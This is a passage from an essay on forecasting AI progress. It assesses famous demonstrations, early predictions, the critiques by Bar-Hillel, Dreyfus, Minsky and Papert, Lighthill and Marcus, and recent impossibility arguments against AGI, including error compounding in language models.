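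A reporter in 1954 could have learned a lot by asking the operator to translate a sentence the reporter had written. Hutchins describes a 1961 conference in England where a group led by Ariadne Lukjanow, formerly of the Georgetown project, presented excellent translations from the newspaper *Pravda* but refused to let anyone try the system on other Russian texts. Hutchins concludes that there had clearly been deception.

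SHRDLU would have been harder to judge by asking it new questions. It might well have given a sensible answer to a new question about its blocks, but it could discuss nothing else. It would have been more useful to ask Winograd how much work it would take to add a second subject, such as cooking, and whether a third would take less. If each new subject takes as much work as the last, the method will never cover everyday conversation.

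### From a demonstration to a date

To predict when a demonstrated technology will be ready, a forecaster needs to know how much it still has to improve and how fast it will improve. A single demonstration shows neither. Suppose a car needs human help every 10 miles, and its makers want it to go a million miles without any. It has to become 100,000 times more reliable, which is about 17 doublings. That will take about 8 years if reliability doubles every six months, but about 33 if it doubles every two years.

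The rate of improvement between two demonstrations can be misleading. Between the DARPA races of 2004 and 2005, the longest drive rose from about 7 miles to 132, or 18-fold in 19 months. At that pace, cars would have been able to drive a million miles without failing by the end of 2010. When Google revealed its self-driving car project in October 2010, its test cars still had people ready to take over. The desert races had no pedestrians, cyclists or junctions, so progress in them was a poor measure of progress in city driving.

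If a method cannot be extended, even an accurate rate of progress cannot predict when the goal will be reached, because that depends on someone inventing another method. In 1954, good machine translation still required much faster computers, large collections of electronic text, and programs that could learn from them. Nobody could have worked out how long those would take by counting the dictionary entries at Georgetown. *Fortune* warned in 1982 of the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program succeed and conclude that further work along the same lines will produce a useful thinking machine. Sometimes an early success is a first step, as with the minivan, but the remaining steps can still take decades.

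A good demonstration should therefore usually raise a forecaster's confidence that something will happen eventually more than their confidence that it will happen within five years.

### Were the old forecasts as bad as people say?

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and tracked down the original sources of many predictions. He found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and some forecasts from that time were badly wrong. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for a computer to beat the reigning champion in a match. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be transforming science by 1978.

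But Muehlhauser also found that people often exaggerate these predictions when they retell them. Simon's best-known prediction, from 1960, is that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. In the same passage, he wrote that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face, so it is unclear whether he meant human-level AI.

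Another often-quoted prediction comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it. The article was careless in other ways. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggested that a Stanford robot could explore the moon on its own for months, though it could barely get along a straight corridor.

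A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what people in the field believed than the more quotable predictions, which came from an optimistic minority. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% thought that computers with adult human intelligence would exist within 20 years, 32% thought they would take 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer, meaning after 2022.

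Some outsiders were not persuaded even then. At a discussion in 1961, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who would become chairman of ALPAC three years later, described the limits of the programs of the day. He said he was no expert on computers, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, told him his general picture was "almost completely false". When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

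Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists if he had spent fewer than 15 hours studying the field, and would probably have sided with the sceptics after more than 40. He admits he cannot be sure, since he knows how things turned out.

### Choosing only the failures

Anyone who tells the history of AI through its disappointments will conclude that demonstrations mislead, because they chose examples that did. Suppose there have been 50 famous demonstrations. Whether 10 or 40 of them led nowhere for decades, a writer can easily find four for an essay, so four such stories are almost no evidence of which figure is closer to the truth. The cases in this section have the same weakness, and they show how demonstrations can mislead but not how often they do.

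Other demonstrations were followed by rapid progress. In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years similar networks were in everyday products. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, reports that most experts were surprised by how much language models improved in 2022 and 2023. A forecaster who had learned from SHRDLU to discount every fluent program would have been surprised too.

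Collections of old forecasts can be unrepresentative as well. Muehlhauser examined 65 published predictions of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. He advises against drawing strong conclusions from such a set. A fairer way to study demonstrations would be to list every one that made the front pages in, say, 1985, 1995 and 2005, and find out what became of each.

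## What became of the best-known critiques of AI?

The best-known critics of AI usually described the systems of their day accurately, and several saw why a method would not lead much further. They were less accurate when they predicted what later methods could not do, or what no machine could ever do. Each critique therefore needs separate assessments of its claims about existing systems, the method behind them, and machines in principle.

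### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel criticized machine translation as an insider. At the time of the field's first conference, held at MIT in 1952, he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on the subject. He visited most of the American research groups in late 1958, and later wrote in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". He defined high quality as the standard of an average qualified translator.

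*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) is an appendix that uses "demonstration" in its older sense of a proof. Bar-Hillel imagined a story in which little John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or a playpen, and Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer tell which one this was. Readers know at once because they know that a toy box fits in a playpen and not in a writing pen.

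Looking at the neighbouring words does not solve the problem. A program that treats "inkstand" as a clue that "pen" means the writing tool will correctly translate "The pen was in the inkstand" but mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen".

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that somebody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know infinitely many facts because they can infer new ones. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. He added that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw such inferences when a person would. The lack of proposals was a good reason to expect no solution soon, but a poor reason to say that no imaginable program could succeed, since a method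 nobody has proposed may still exist.

In *Fictitious Sentences in Language* (1959), Margaret Masterman of the Cambridge Language Research Unit had already replied to an earlier version of the argument, objecting that English speakers did not understand the sentence either. She wanted a counterexample to come from a real text, with at least a page of context, and to pass a test showing that people could translate it. She then wrote a longer story about John and suggested that a program could look for frequent phrases in it, such as "in the pen". But her story mentions a play-pen before the box goes into it, which reveals the meaning of "pen". Her more general idea, that a machine could work out a word's meaning from the words around it, has lasted much better than her example.

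For decades Bar-Hillel looked right. Macklovitch (1995) still accepted that a translator needs knowledge from outside language and the ability to reason about it. Neural translation systems at first still struggled with sentences that required common sense. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced 1,200 test items of this kind, each with two contrasting translations. Neural systems preferred the right one 60.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

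In mid-2024 the translator Michael Farrell had Bar-Hillel's original sentence translated into Italian by several programs. *You, human* (Farrell, 2024) reports that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, translated "pen" as the writing tool, while Google Translate and DeepL chose a word for an enclosure, such as a sheep pen. Farrell did not think this refuted Bar-Hillel, because John might live on a farm. But a sheep pen, like a playpen, is big enough for the box, which was the point of the example. A better objection to treating the result as a refutation is that a program choosing between two meanings will be right half the time by luck.

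Much stronger evidence now comes from *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026), which found that the leading language models picked the right meaning of a word from a dictionary's list about 95% of the time. On the hardest items, they were still worse than expert lexicographers at very fine distinctions, but the gap mostly disappeared at coarser ones.

Machine translation has reached the standard Bar-Hillel set, at least for some languages and texts. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) looked at an annual competition in which expert raters mark errors in both human and machine translations. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 the best machine translation beat it in all three pairs (English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese).

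Bar-Hillel was therefore right about the systems of 1960 and their reliance on dictionaries and hand-written rules, but wrong about what machines could do in principle.

### The parts of Bar-Hillel's critique that still hold

Bar-Hillel also offered to produce Russian sentences that any translation program of the near future would get wrong. Someone could still make that offer for today's programs. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples that nearly all of the models tested, usually eight or more out of ten, mistranslated. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The leading models used a feminine word for "nurses" when translating it into Czech, although only men can hold that record.

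The best model passed about 40% of the harder text examples selected for evaluation. This score does not measure how well it translates ordinary text, because contributors kept an example only if most models failed it, and they made about ten attempts for each one they submitted. Selecting examples this way lowers the score, which is the opposite of making a robot look more capable by showing only its best attempt out of ten in a video.

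The benchmark also shows that the models failed mostly because they didn't notice the difficulty in each example, not because they couldn't translate it. When Zouhar and colleagues told several models what to watch out for, the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%, though some of the hints nearly gave away the answer.

In 1960 Bar-Hillel warned against accepting text that read smoothly but was only "95%" likely to be correct, because readers might not notice the mistakes. In the 2026 study, people fluent in both languages rated the human translations 81 out of 100 and the best model's 77. After they read the rules describing the likely errors, they rated the human translations 91 and the model's 68.

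Bar-Hillel was too optimistic about his own alternative to full automation, in which a person corrected a machine's drafts. He expected that commercial centres working this way might soon be practical, but six years later the ALPAC committee found that correcting the drafts took longer than translating from scratch. He remained pessimistic about fully automatic translation, writing that its quality "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

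### Dreyfus and the chess program

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus came to the subject through his brother Stuart, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. RAND hired Hubert as a consultant to evaluate the work of Newell and Simon (Brey, 2001). His report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), described a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition.

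He thought the difficulties had a common cause. A digital computer needs explicit, unambiguous facts, but in everyday life there is no complete list of the facts that might matter. Someone betting on a horse looks at its age, its jockey and its past races, but occasionally the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program could never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them, it would sometimes miss what a person would notice.

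Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas. He thought computers could handle rote association and simple formal tasks such as draughts, but complex formal tasks such as chess only to a small extent. He called the fourth area, which included ordinary language and the recognition of varied patterns, "totally intractable". He thought progress there would need a different sort of computer, and that the only existing prototype was the human brain.

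Hubert Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". People often retell this statement about existing programs as a prediction. For instance, *Chess.com*'s article *MacHack Attack* says he asserted that no program could beat even a ten-year-old. He actually reported that one had lost to a ten-year-old in 1960, and he called the limits on searching through chess moves "only a practical objection". His claim about amateur chess was probably out of date, though. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, a program by MIT students could beat amateurs by 1962.

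In 1967 Dreyfus lost in 37 moves to Mac Hack VI, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, according to the game record at *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. The anthropology blog CASTAC reports that Greenblatt later said Dreyfus wasn't a particularly good player. Dreyfus agreed and called himself a rank amateur. The game was therefore a fair test of whether a program could play amateur chess, and Mac Hack passed. But the win was not evidence about translation or everyday judgement, which mattered much more to Dreyfus's argument.

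In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of assuming that if he could not imagine how an algorithm would do a job, no algorithm could do it. Papert particularly enjoyed Dreyfus's argument that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. In 2024 Google DeepMind showed a robot that could beat beginners at the game.

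Later events also undercut Dreyfus's horse-racing example. From the late 1980s, Bill Benter made a fortune in Hong Kong with a statistical program that estimated each horse's chances. The program only had to estimate the odds better than most other gamblers, which did not require considering every possible fact. Dreyfus had granted that a program might do better than the average tipster, but he underestimated how much better.

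His criticism of the method was much better, as both Cyc's failure and the later success of translation programs that learned from examples suggest.

Dreyfus's defenders can say that neural networks are the different sort of computer he had asked for. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who wanted a machine that worked with patterns and "vague similarities" and whose individual components did not have simple, easily described functions. This describes neural networks fairly well. But today's networks run on digital computers, which Dreyfus said lacked any tolerance of ambiguity "by definition". A network can treat two words as roughly similar even though every number in it is exact. Dreyfus had confused the machine with the kind of program people were then writing for it.

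### What Minsky and Papert proved

The next critique, Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*, included mathematical proofs. It analysed the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s and that learned to classify simple patterns. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is above a threshold.

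The usual example is "exclusive or", or XOR, which means that exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the inputs x₁ and x₂, the weights w₁ and w₂, and the threshold θ. The four cases require the following:

| x₁ | x₂ | Correct answer | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

The two middle conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ. That contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works, however long anyone trains the machine.

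An extra layer lets a network detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output unit turns on if the first unit is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew this, and their theorems covered machines with a single layer of adjustable weights, although these machines could also have fixed detectors, each connected to several points of a picture.

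One theorem concerns parity, the task of deciding whether an odd number of points in a picture are on. (XOR is parity for two points.) Computing parity for a picture with n points requires at least one detector that looks at all n of them.

Suppose instead that each detector takes input from at most k points. Parity does not depend on the order of the points, so one can average the weighted sum over all their rearrangements. The result depends only on m, the number of points that are on, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m goes from 0 to n, the correct answer changes n times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least n. Minsky and Papert also proved that deciding whether a figure is in one piece requires detectors with more and more inputs as the picture grows.

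These theorems, published in 1969, still hold. The book's mistake was a guess about networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert's intuitive judgement was that the extension to such networks would be "sterile", and they called for research to confirm or reject it. Researchers rejected it in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train the weights in the hidden layers. This method works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. XOR was one of their examples.

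*Perceptrons* (1969) was probably not the only reason few researchers worked on neural networks in the years that followed, though people often blame it. It surely discouraged some of them, particularly those who forgot the limited scope of its proof. But enthusiasm and money had begun moving to symbolic AI before the book came out, and nobody yet had a good way to train networks with several layers.

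### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In Britain, a critic with no experience of AI affected funding more directly. The Science Research Council, which paid for much university research, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to assess the field. In his 1973 report, Lighthill approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain. He was much harsher about work meant to connect the two, especially on general-purpose robots, and concluded that no part of AI had yet had the major impact its researchers had promised.

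He gave the combinatorial explosion as a general reason for the disappointments. When a program searches through possible sequences of actions, the number of sequences multiplies at every step. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering about 1.8 billion (35⁶) sequences, and looking eight moves ahead means over two trillion. Methods that worked in a small laboratory world could therefore fail badly in a larger one.

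John McCarthy replied that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and already had ways to reduce it. A chess program can stop examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move a mistake. If it happens to try the best moves first, this reduces the 1.8 billion final positions to about 86,000. This makes the explosion much slower but doesn't stop it, because the number of positions still grows 35-fold for every two further moves searched.

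The best chess programs in 1973 played like good club amateurs, as Lighthill said. The program that beat the world champion in 1997 combined pruning with special hardware that examined some 200 million positions a second. Later programs learned from experience which moves were worth examining, so they needed to search far fewer positions. Lighthill was right that general search would not be enough, but he underestimated how much programs could achieve with better-guided search.

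After the report, the council cut its support, and AI research continued at only a few British universities until large-scale government funding returned in 1983. The report was only one reason for the cuts. Britain's leading group, at Edinburgh, was already divided by quarrels, and the council had commissioned the report partly because it was unsure what to fund. The cuts are also weak evidence of whether Lighthill was right, since they would have reduced British progress either way.

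### Marcus and Alexander on scaling

Marcus's 2018 paper discussed deep learning as it was at the time, and he presented the technique as one tool among several rather than something to abandon. His ten problems included the need for data, weak extrapolation, difficulty with nested structure, poor open-ended inference, opacity, and answers that people could not fully trust.

Later models overcame several of these limitations. They follow long, nested sentences, write working programs and solve research-level problems in mathematics. They can also learn a new task from a few examples in a request, but they must first train on an enormous amount of text, so Marcus's complaint about data still applies in a different form. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, trained on about 300 billion words and fragments of words, thousands of times what a child hears. Researchers still mostly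 cannot explain how a large network reaches a particular answer. The answers also still need checking, as the nurses in the Czech translation show.

In 2022 Marcus and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, debated scaling, which means making networks larger and training them on more data. Alexander pointed out that new models kept getting Marcus's old test questions right. For example, GPT-2 had failed to work out that clothes left at a dry cleaner's and not collected were still there, but its successor, GPT-3, answered correctly. Marcus thought the same kinds of error would keep turning up in new questions. Both were right, but errors that disappear with each new model are poor evidence of a permanent limit.

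Alexander also described Marcus as saying that GPT's failures proved statistical AI was a dead end. Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he had called the failures "evidence (not proof)". He cited a new 442-author study of language models, which found that some abilities improved with scale and others did not.

They then gave probabilities, which made their disagreement much clearer:

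| Claim | Marcus | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| AI will need a paradigm shift | 90% | 60% |
| AI will need symbol manipulation | 80% | 34% |

Marcus's estimates imply an 89% chance (80 divided by 90) that a paradigm shift, if needed, would involve symbols. Alexander's imply 57%. Both figures assume that needing symbols counts as one kind of paradigm shift. Both men thought that scaling would probably not be enough, which is easy to miss in accounts that cast them as a believer and a sceptic. Marcus put the chance of reaching AGI with scaling and existing types of network alone at less than 20%. He also acknowledged that he could be right about needing a shift but wrong about what it would be.

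It is hard to say who was right because people can disagree about what counts as a paradigm shift. Marcus gave the example of a system in which a language model is only one component, alongside a memory that stores explicit statements. Many current systems partly fit this description because they keep notes and search documents. Their developers also train them by trial and error as well as on text. As with the hybrids discussed earlier, both sides can cite these systems as support, since a large neural network descended from GPT-3 still provides most of their abilities.

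Marcus also promised to admit his error in a video if "GPT-10", built just like GPT-3 but bigger, could understand whole novels and films. Models can now take in both and answer questions about them, but they are not simply bigger versions of GPT-3, so this does not settle that question either.

### How well does the pattern hold?

The scores come out as follows.

| Critique | Systems of the day | The method | Machines in principle |
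|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel | Right | Right about dictionaries and hand-written rules | Wrong |
| Dreyfus | Mostly right, but probably wrong about amateur chess | Right about explicit rules for everyday life | Wrong about digital computers |
| Minsky and Papert | Right | Right about one layer, wrong about several | No general claim |
| Lighthill | Mostly right | Right about general search, too pessimistic about better guidance | No proof of impossibility offered |
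| Marcus | Mostly right | Partly right about deep learning, undecided about scaling | No such claim |

Critics were more accurate about existing systems than about anything else, but this is not very impressive, since anyone who has watched a program fail can report that it fails. Only two cases here, Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus, support the claim that critics are wrong about what AI can do in principle. More often, critics saw correctly that a method had reached its limits but underestimated what people would do next.

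Minsky and Papert's theorems are the clearest counterexample to the idea that critics are wrong about what machines can do in principle. Minsky and Papert proved their claims about an exactly defined class of machines, so no later system could refute them. Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess shows that critics can also be wrong about what machines can already do.

Critics were sometimes also right about how long a weakness would last. Bar-Hillel's more cautious statement, that high-quality automatic translation would not come "in the foreseeable future", held for about half a century. Minsky and Papert's doubts about networks with several layers held for 17 years, while the leading models failed Marcus's question about the dry cleaner's for only a few months after he published it. All three critiques identified a real weakness. How long each weakness lasted depended on whether someone already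 had a method that could remove it, and on how much work that method still needed.

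## When does an impossibility argument settle the matter?

An impossibility argument settles a dispute about AI if its mathematics is correct and its assumptions are true of the systems in dispute. The mathematics is usually correct, but most such arguments make assumptions that aren't true of those systems. Four well-known recent arguments against current AI methods all rule out less than they seem to.

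Readers can check an impossibility argument by identifying exactly what the theorem rules out, what its author assumed, and which step connects the theorem to real systems. Minsky and Papert's theorems about perceptrons pass this check for networks with one layer of adjustable weights, but not for the networks people use now. An example from physics is more instructive because hardly anyone looked for the weak step for twenty years.

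### Von Neumann, Bohm and Bell

Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probabilities of what a measurement will show. Some physicists, including Einstein, suspected this description was incomplete. Perhaps each particle had further properties, known as hidden variables, that fixed every result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that such variables could not exist unless quantum mechanics was false.

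The physicist John Bell learned of the proof as a student, from a book by Max Born, and put the question aside. In 1952 he "saw the impossible done", as he recalls in *On the Impossible Pilot Wave* (1982). David Bohm had published a theory with hidden variables, developing an idea Louis de Broglie put forward in 1927. In this theory a particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides its movement. Anyone who knew the wave and the starting position exactly could calculate where the particle would end up. Nobody knows the starting position exactly, so the results look random, and their statistics match those of ordinary quantum mechanics (leaving relativity aside).

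Von Neumann must therefore have assumed something that is not true of Bohm's theory. Bell illustrated the faulty assumption with spin, a property that physicists can measure along any direction. For an electron the result is always +½ or −½, in suitable units. Take two perpendicular directions, *x* and *y*, and the diagonal *d* halfway between them. In quantum mechanics the averages over many electrons obey

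$$\text{average}(S_d) = \frac{\text{average}(S_x) + \text{average}(S_y)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If the electrons all have their spin along the diagonal, for example, the averages are about 0.354 for *x*, 0.354 for *y* and 0.5 for *d*, which satisfy the relation. Von Neumann assumed that the same relation would hold if hidden variables fixed the result for each electron. But then the right-hand side could only be 0 or ±0.707, while the left-hand side has to be ±0.5. No hidden variables could meet this condition, but the experiments don't require them to, because measuring spin along three directions takes three different experiments and only the averages have to satisfy the relation.

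In *Homer nodded*, Mermin and Schack (2018) count four assumptions in von Neumann's argument and show that physicists can drop this assumption for the individual particles without changing quantum mechanics. They also note that Grete Hermann published the same criticism in 1935. Bell did not know of it when he published his own in 1966.

Jeffrey Bub, in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (2010), and Dennis Dieks, in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018), dispute that von Neumann made a mistake. They argue that Bell misread him, and that he meant only that hidden variables could not have the same mathematical form as ordinary quantum quantities. Mermin and Schack reject this reading. Even if Bub and Dieks are right, the theorem ruled out much less than Born told his readers.

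Bohm's theory showed that something was wrong with the usual conclusion but did not identify the error. Hermann had found the weak step 17 years earlier, though her criticism stayed little known. She offered no rival theory, so it would have been true to say that she had "built nothing", but that would not have answered her criticism.

Bell ended his article with the remark that "what is proved by impossibility proofs is lack of imagination", but he made an exception for proofs about local causality, which include his own theorem of 1964. That theorem excludes hidden variables only if distant events cannot influence each other instantly. Bohm's theory allows such influences, so it is not a counterexample. Bell advised testing general reasoning against simple models, which also works well for arguments about AI.

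### Are minds too irregular to model?

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), Landgrebe and Smith defend their claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They think the mind is entirely physical. They argue that a person and the surrounding world together form a complex system, which keeps changing, exchanges energy with its environment and behaves differently in different contexts. They say that mathematics can model such systems only in part and that computers can only run mathematical models. They conclude that no computer can do everything a mind does.

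The formal part of the argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, rolling one die 6,000 times gives an average of about 3.5, and so does rolling 6,000 dice once.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 is 1.05. But if a player wins and loses equally often, their money shrinks by about 5% a round, because a win and a loss together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. If everyone starts with $100, then after 100 rounds a few very lucky players bring the expected average to about $13,000, while the typical player has 52 cents.

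The usual guarantees in machine learning assume that the situations in which a system is used come from the same distribution as its training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the two distributions always differ and good results in training guarantee nothing about performance in use.

That last step is correct, but a system without a guarantee can still succeed. Bell's advice also helps here. Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of coins with two heads and coins with two tails, and gives you one. Your tosses will never average the factory's 50% heads, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet after a single toss you can predict all the others, so non-ergodicity alone does not prevent learning. Landgrebe and Smith say that their gambling example does not generalise to real complex systems, and they would presumably say the same of the coins. But then their argument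 has to depend on its remaining premise, that nobody can obtain good enough models of complex systems, which is what their opponents dispute.

It is hard to name a task that the argument rules out and AI does not already do. In earlier work, Landgrebe and Smith argued that AI models could not emulate dialogue, because the speakers' intentions and the context keep shifting. Language models now hold long conversations in which the subject changes. Landgrebe and Smith can call these partial models, and they accept that language models are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully. But each partial success the argument allows makes it less useful for forecasting the next one.

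They do make one testable prediction, that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training material and that constantly renewed tests will show this. Models have already written proofs and programs that nobody had written before, which counts against the prediction unless "absent" means something much stronger than new. They also concede that models make measurable progress on tests designed to exclude leaked answers, and that flaws in the benchmarks they criticise would not prove their thesis.

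### What universal approximation leaves out

Landgrebe and Smith also answer two theoretical arguments for AGI, and their case is stronger here. One argument starts from the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function on a bounded region (including its edges) and any margin of error above zero, the theorem guarantees that some neural network with a single hidden layer approximates the function to within that margin everywhere in the region. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what someone perceives to what they do, it seems to follow that a large enough network can be intelligent.

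They list three restrictions on the theorem. It establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a finite set of examples will find them. It covers only a bounded region, whereas people keep meeting situations outside any region fixed beforehand. It also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, and they doubt that one exists for human behaviour.

Because the universal approximation theorem doesn't show that training will find the right weights, it isn't evidence that bigger networks will succeed. Suppose a network has 100 inputs and must report whether an odd number of the inputs in a secret subset are on. A fairly small network can do this perfectly. But there are about 10³⁰ possible subsets, and the usual training method, which adjusts the weights gradually, gets almost no information about which one is right until it has nearly found it. The evidence that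 training works on language comes from training networks on language. Builders who treat universal approximation as a guarantee therefore make the same kind of mistake as critics who apply an impossibility theorem beyond what it proves.

The other argument for AGI is that a brain is a physical system and a computer can simulate any physical system. The physicist David Deutsch proposed the second premise in 1985, with a quantum computer as the simulator. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this premise is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require the equations for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their starting state, which nobody can measure. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events and could not predict an open environment.

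Landgrebe and Smith's point about measurement is a good reason not to expect AGI from copying a brain particle by particle, but AI companies are not trying to do that. Their point about prediction is weaker. A person also lives through only one course of events in a non-ergodic world and cannot predict it, but is still intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith accept that human brains respond sensibly to such a world without any preparation. So at least one physical system manages without a complete model of its surroundings, and they still have to show why a machine would need one.

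### Is learning to be human intractable?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a formal proof. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to create human-like AI by machine learning. She gets perfect data, consisting of situations and the ways people behave in them, and can use any learning method that exists or ever will. The standard is very low. With some reasonable probability, she has to produce a program that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance.

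Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this is intractable, meaning that the time any method needs grows very steeply as the situations become more complex. For a situation described by *n* = 100 binary digits, a method that needs *n*³ steps takes a million steps, but one that needs 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰. They infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only looks human. In Radboud University's June 2026 press release, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij repeats that AI systems can never be trained to reach human-level cognition.

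The proof relies on an earlier result about a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of binary digits, each with a yes-or-no label. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Telling which is the case is known to be intractable. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a fast method existed for learning human-like behaviour.
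2. Give this method examples from the puzzle's source.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples.
4. If the program beats chance, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, none does.
5. That would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the step where the method receives the puzzle's examples. A method that can learn human behaviour might well fail on these examples, because they need not resemble human behaviour. In the formal proof, the data can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including one with labels produced by a secret code designed to be unbreakable. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved only that no method quickly learns every such distribution, and computer scientists have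 known since the 1980s that some simple functions are unlearnable in this sense.

Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. It would show the same about learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

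He compares the mistake to one about SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. No known method solves every case quickly, but a simple method quickly solves any case in which each condition mentions at most two variables. So anyone who wants to show that a particular case is hard has to examine that case.

To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and a demonstration that it contains something unlearnable. Guerzhoy considers the possibility that this is people's ability to carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results look like noise. But people usually do long calculations on paper, and if the data include their written steps, learning may become much easier. A repaired proof would also have to deal with learning methods designed for a particular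 kind of data. Guerzhoy claims to have shown only that nobody has proved it infeasible to learn human-like behaviour, not that it is feasible.

The theorem's low standard creates another difficulty for van Rooij and colleagues, who say that real AI systems fail to meet even this standard. A language model guessing among 50,000 possible next words, or pieces of words, would be right about once in 50,000 times, and real models do far better than that on text people have written. The theorem is about how difficulty grows with complexity, so success with situations of any one size cannot refute it. But if a theorem appears to rule out something that ordinary systems do every day, one should re-examine how it applies to those systems.

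### Do errors compound?

LeCun's best-known argument against language models applies the earlier point that small error rates spoil long tasks to text, which a model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) supposed that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

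$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 1,000-step task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

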